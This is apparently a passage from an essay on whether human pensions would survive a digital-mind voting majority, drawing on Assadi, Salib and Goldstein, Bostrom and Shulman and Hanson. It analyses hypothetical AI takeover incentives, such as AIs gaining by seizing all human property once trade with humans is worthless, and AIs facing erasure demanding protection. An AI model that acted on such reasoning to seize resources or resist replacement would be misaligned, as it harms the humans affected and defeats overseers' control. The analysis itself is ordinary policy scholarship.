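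In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview, Filan suggested that AIs could deny property rights to everyone who produces nothing and keep them for everyone else. Assadi answered that newer models would eventually make today's useful AIs obsolete, so they would not want a norm that allowed others to liquidate the useless. Obsolescence would thus play the role for AIs that old age plays for human workers. However, Assadi preferred not to rely heavily on the analogy with human retirees, because people have special norms about the old.

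Assadi's argument applies much more strongly to savings than to pensions. Investors panic when a government seizes factories, but they have little reason to when it cuts a transfer. Americans kept investing after Congress ended poor families' entitlement to cash aid in 1996. In Latvia, pension cuts helped the government obtain an international bailout, and the ruling that restored pensions cast doubt on that bailout. A digital majority could therefore fully respect property and still stop paying pensions.

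In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the lawyer Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that under present law humans and advanced AIs face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do best to disable the other first, although both would be better off at peace. A grand treaty would not help, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that both sides can profit from billions of small trades.

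Suppose that trade with humans is worth 1 a year to the AIs, and seizing everything humans own is worth 10 once. Ignoring interest and losses from a fight, AIs that expect to trade for more than ten years do better by keeping the peace. If humans have nothing to sell, trade is worth 0 and the AIs gain more by seizing human property immediately. Salib and Goldstein think humans will have something to sell for longer than many expect, because AI labour could become so valuable that AIs would leave their least valuable tasks to humans. Retirees, however, don't sell their labour. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that rights which help one side only at the other's expense can keep the peace. A tax-funded pension for humans would be such a right.

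### The five supports under a digital majority

The table's judgements on each support are inferences from how pensions have fared among humans. They assume that digital minds do nearly all the work and would have to pay.

| Support | Emulated people, who remember human lives | AI systems that never had one |
|---|---|---|
| Senior votes | Vanish if every copy can vote | Vanish if AIs can vote |
| Family ties | Weaken, and cover very few humans | Vanish, unless designers create a substitute |
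| Earned entitlement | Lasts for humans who worked, weakens for later ones | Weakens, and may reverse |
| Expected old age | Vanishes | Vanishes |
| Legal protection | Lasts for property, weakens for pensions | The same, if AIs depend on the same law |

In a hypothetical country, 100 million human voters all live on pensions, and there are one million digital voters. The number of digital voters doubles every month, the growth rate Hanson assumed for the em economy. Caplan doesn't find that rate credible, but if the number doubled every year, the table would show years instead of months.

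| Month | Digital voters, millions | Humans' share of the vote, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 |
| 6 | 64 | 61 |
| 7 | 128 | 44 |
| 8 | 256 | 28 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2 |

After eight months, humans would cast about the same share of votes as people over 65 in Britain. British retirees have allies in their fifties who will soon draw a pension, but humans would have no such allies, and their share would keep falling. Anyone who could pay for the hardware could create more voters. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that societies must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds that reliably support a cause.

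A person who had voted for thirty years before becoming an emulation would have a strong claim to keep that vote. His thousandth copy would have a much weaker claim, and the copies might share a single vote. AI systems would start without the vote, and humans could refuse to grant it. Human votes would then keep their power, but a huge working population would pay taxes it could not vote on, and Assadi expects that kind of exclusion to cause revolt. Losing elections might matter less than the table suggests, since autocracies have spent about as much on pensions as similar democracies. But the workers in those autocracies had parents and expected to grow old, unlike AI systems.

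Emulated people ("ems") would remember their parents and children, and many would presumably want them to be comfortable. But if most ems descended from 300 people, each with 50 living relatives, these ties would cover at most 15,000 of the world's eight billion humans. The ems could support those relatives with private gifts, without a universal pension. Differences in speed would also strain the ties. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 19 years between weekly phone calls from its mother, and could finish a century-long career in about five weeks of her time. Fresh copies made from an old scan would remember her more vividly, so the tie would not necessarily fade over generations as it does in human families.

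AI systems have no human relatives, but their designers could train them to care about people, and some might grow attached to humans they worked with. This concern could be stronger than family feeling and reach far more people. Assadi, however, expects it to drift as later AIs become less like the first ones humans made. Filan observed that if designers could make AIs reliably generous, humans would hardly need property rights for protection.

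Humans who had worked for forty years could claim to have earned support from digital taxpayers, as retirees now claim to have earned their pensions. Emulated people would probably understand this claim, because they would remember paying into pension schemes themselves. Ida May Fuller's case suggests that the contributions need not be large. But humans born after their species had stopped working would have contributed nothing. They could only claim something like an inheritance, on the grounds that their ancestors had built the digital economy.

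AI systems might believe that humans owe them, rather than the reverse. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AIs could deserve compensation for the restrictions that humans placed on them for safety, or for the benefits the AIs brought. AIs that had worked for years without pay would also have a record of contributions, possibly longer than any human's. Being different in kind would not help humans either. Dutch respondents ranked immigrants below natives with the same record, and there is no obvious reason why digital minds would lack such preferences.

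Like the Union veterans, humans would be drawing pensions from taxpayers who could never qualify for one. But humans can have children, so their number would not fall to zero as the veterans' did. If digital minds followed the pattern of human pension reforms, they would probably protect humans who were already drawing a pension and offer much less to those born later. The United States treated elderly immigrants this way in 1997.

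Economic growth could make even an open group cheap to support. Suppose human pensions cost 10% of output and keep the same purchasing power. After ten doublings of the economy, they would cost about 0.01%, and voters might tolerate them out of habit. Humans would fall very far behind the average income, as pensioners do in a growing economy when pensions rise only with prices. The danger is that their pensions might not keep up with the price of land, food and energy if digital minds were bidding for the same resources.

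In Browning's model, pensions win majority support because most voters expect to draw one soon. No digital mind expects to become an old human, so digital voters would lack this motive. Hanson's retired ems and Assadi's obsolete AIs are attempts to supply a substitute. A digital worker that feared obsolescence might well vote for a scheme to support obsolete minds, and pay into it so that later workers would do the same. But that motive does not require the scheme to include humans.

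Cost would be a reason to leave humans out of a retirement system for digital minds. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the cost of running a digital mind is roughly proportional to its speed, even at speeds well above human. A brain emulation that slowed from 1,000 times human speed to human speed would cut its running costs by about 99.9%. Retired emulations could be very cheap to support, while retired humans would still need food, housing and medicine.

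Emulated people would remember expecting to grow old, which might make it easier for them to sympathise with human retirees. It is unclear whether AI systems would want to retire. Assadi speculated that they might work harder if they could enjoy their wealth later, but he and Filan agreed that a company building a worker would prefer one without that wish. Shulman and Bostrom expect that economic pressure will often lead to obsolete minds being erased and replaced with better ones. Workers facing erasure would have a strong motive to demand protection, unless their designers had made them indifferent to being erased.

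Legal protection would probably be the longest-lasting support. Hanson argued in 2009 that if digital minds relied on the same courts and contracts to protect their own wealth, they would put that wealth at risk by violating humans' legal rights. Emulated people might bring their legal identities with them, including property, marriages and perhaps their own pension rights. AI systems would depend on human law only if it gave them something to lose, which is why Assadi, Salib and Goldstein want to grant them rights early. In *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, a critic found Bostrom and Shulman's approach too conservative and doubted that present concepts of rights would survive the arrival of much more powerful minds. If they didn't, shared law might not protect humans much either.

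This protection would be weaker for pensions than for property. Courts have mostly blocked only sudden or unequal cuts. The German test for treating a pension as property requires contributions, so humans who had never worked would fail it. A digital parliament could therefore phase out human pensions without breaking these rules.

Courts have also asked governments to give retirees time to adjust, but the value of that rule depends on whose time they count. If forty years' notice were measured in the time of minds that run 1,000 times faster than humans, humans would get about two weeks, the same notice Latvia gave its working pensioners in 2009.
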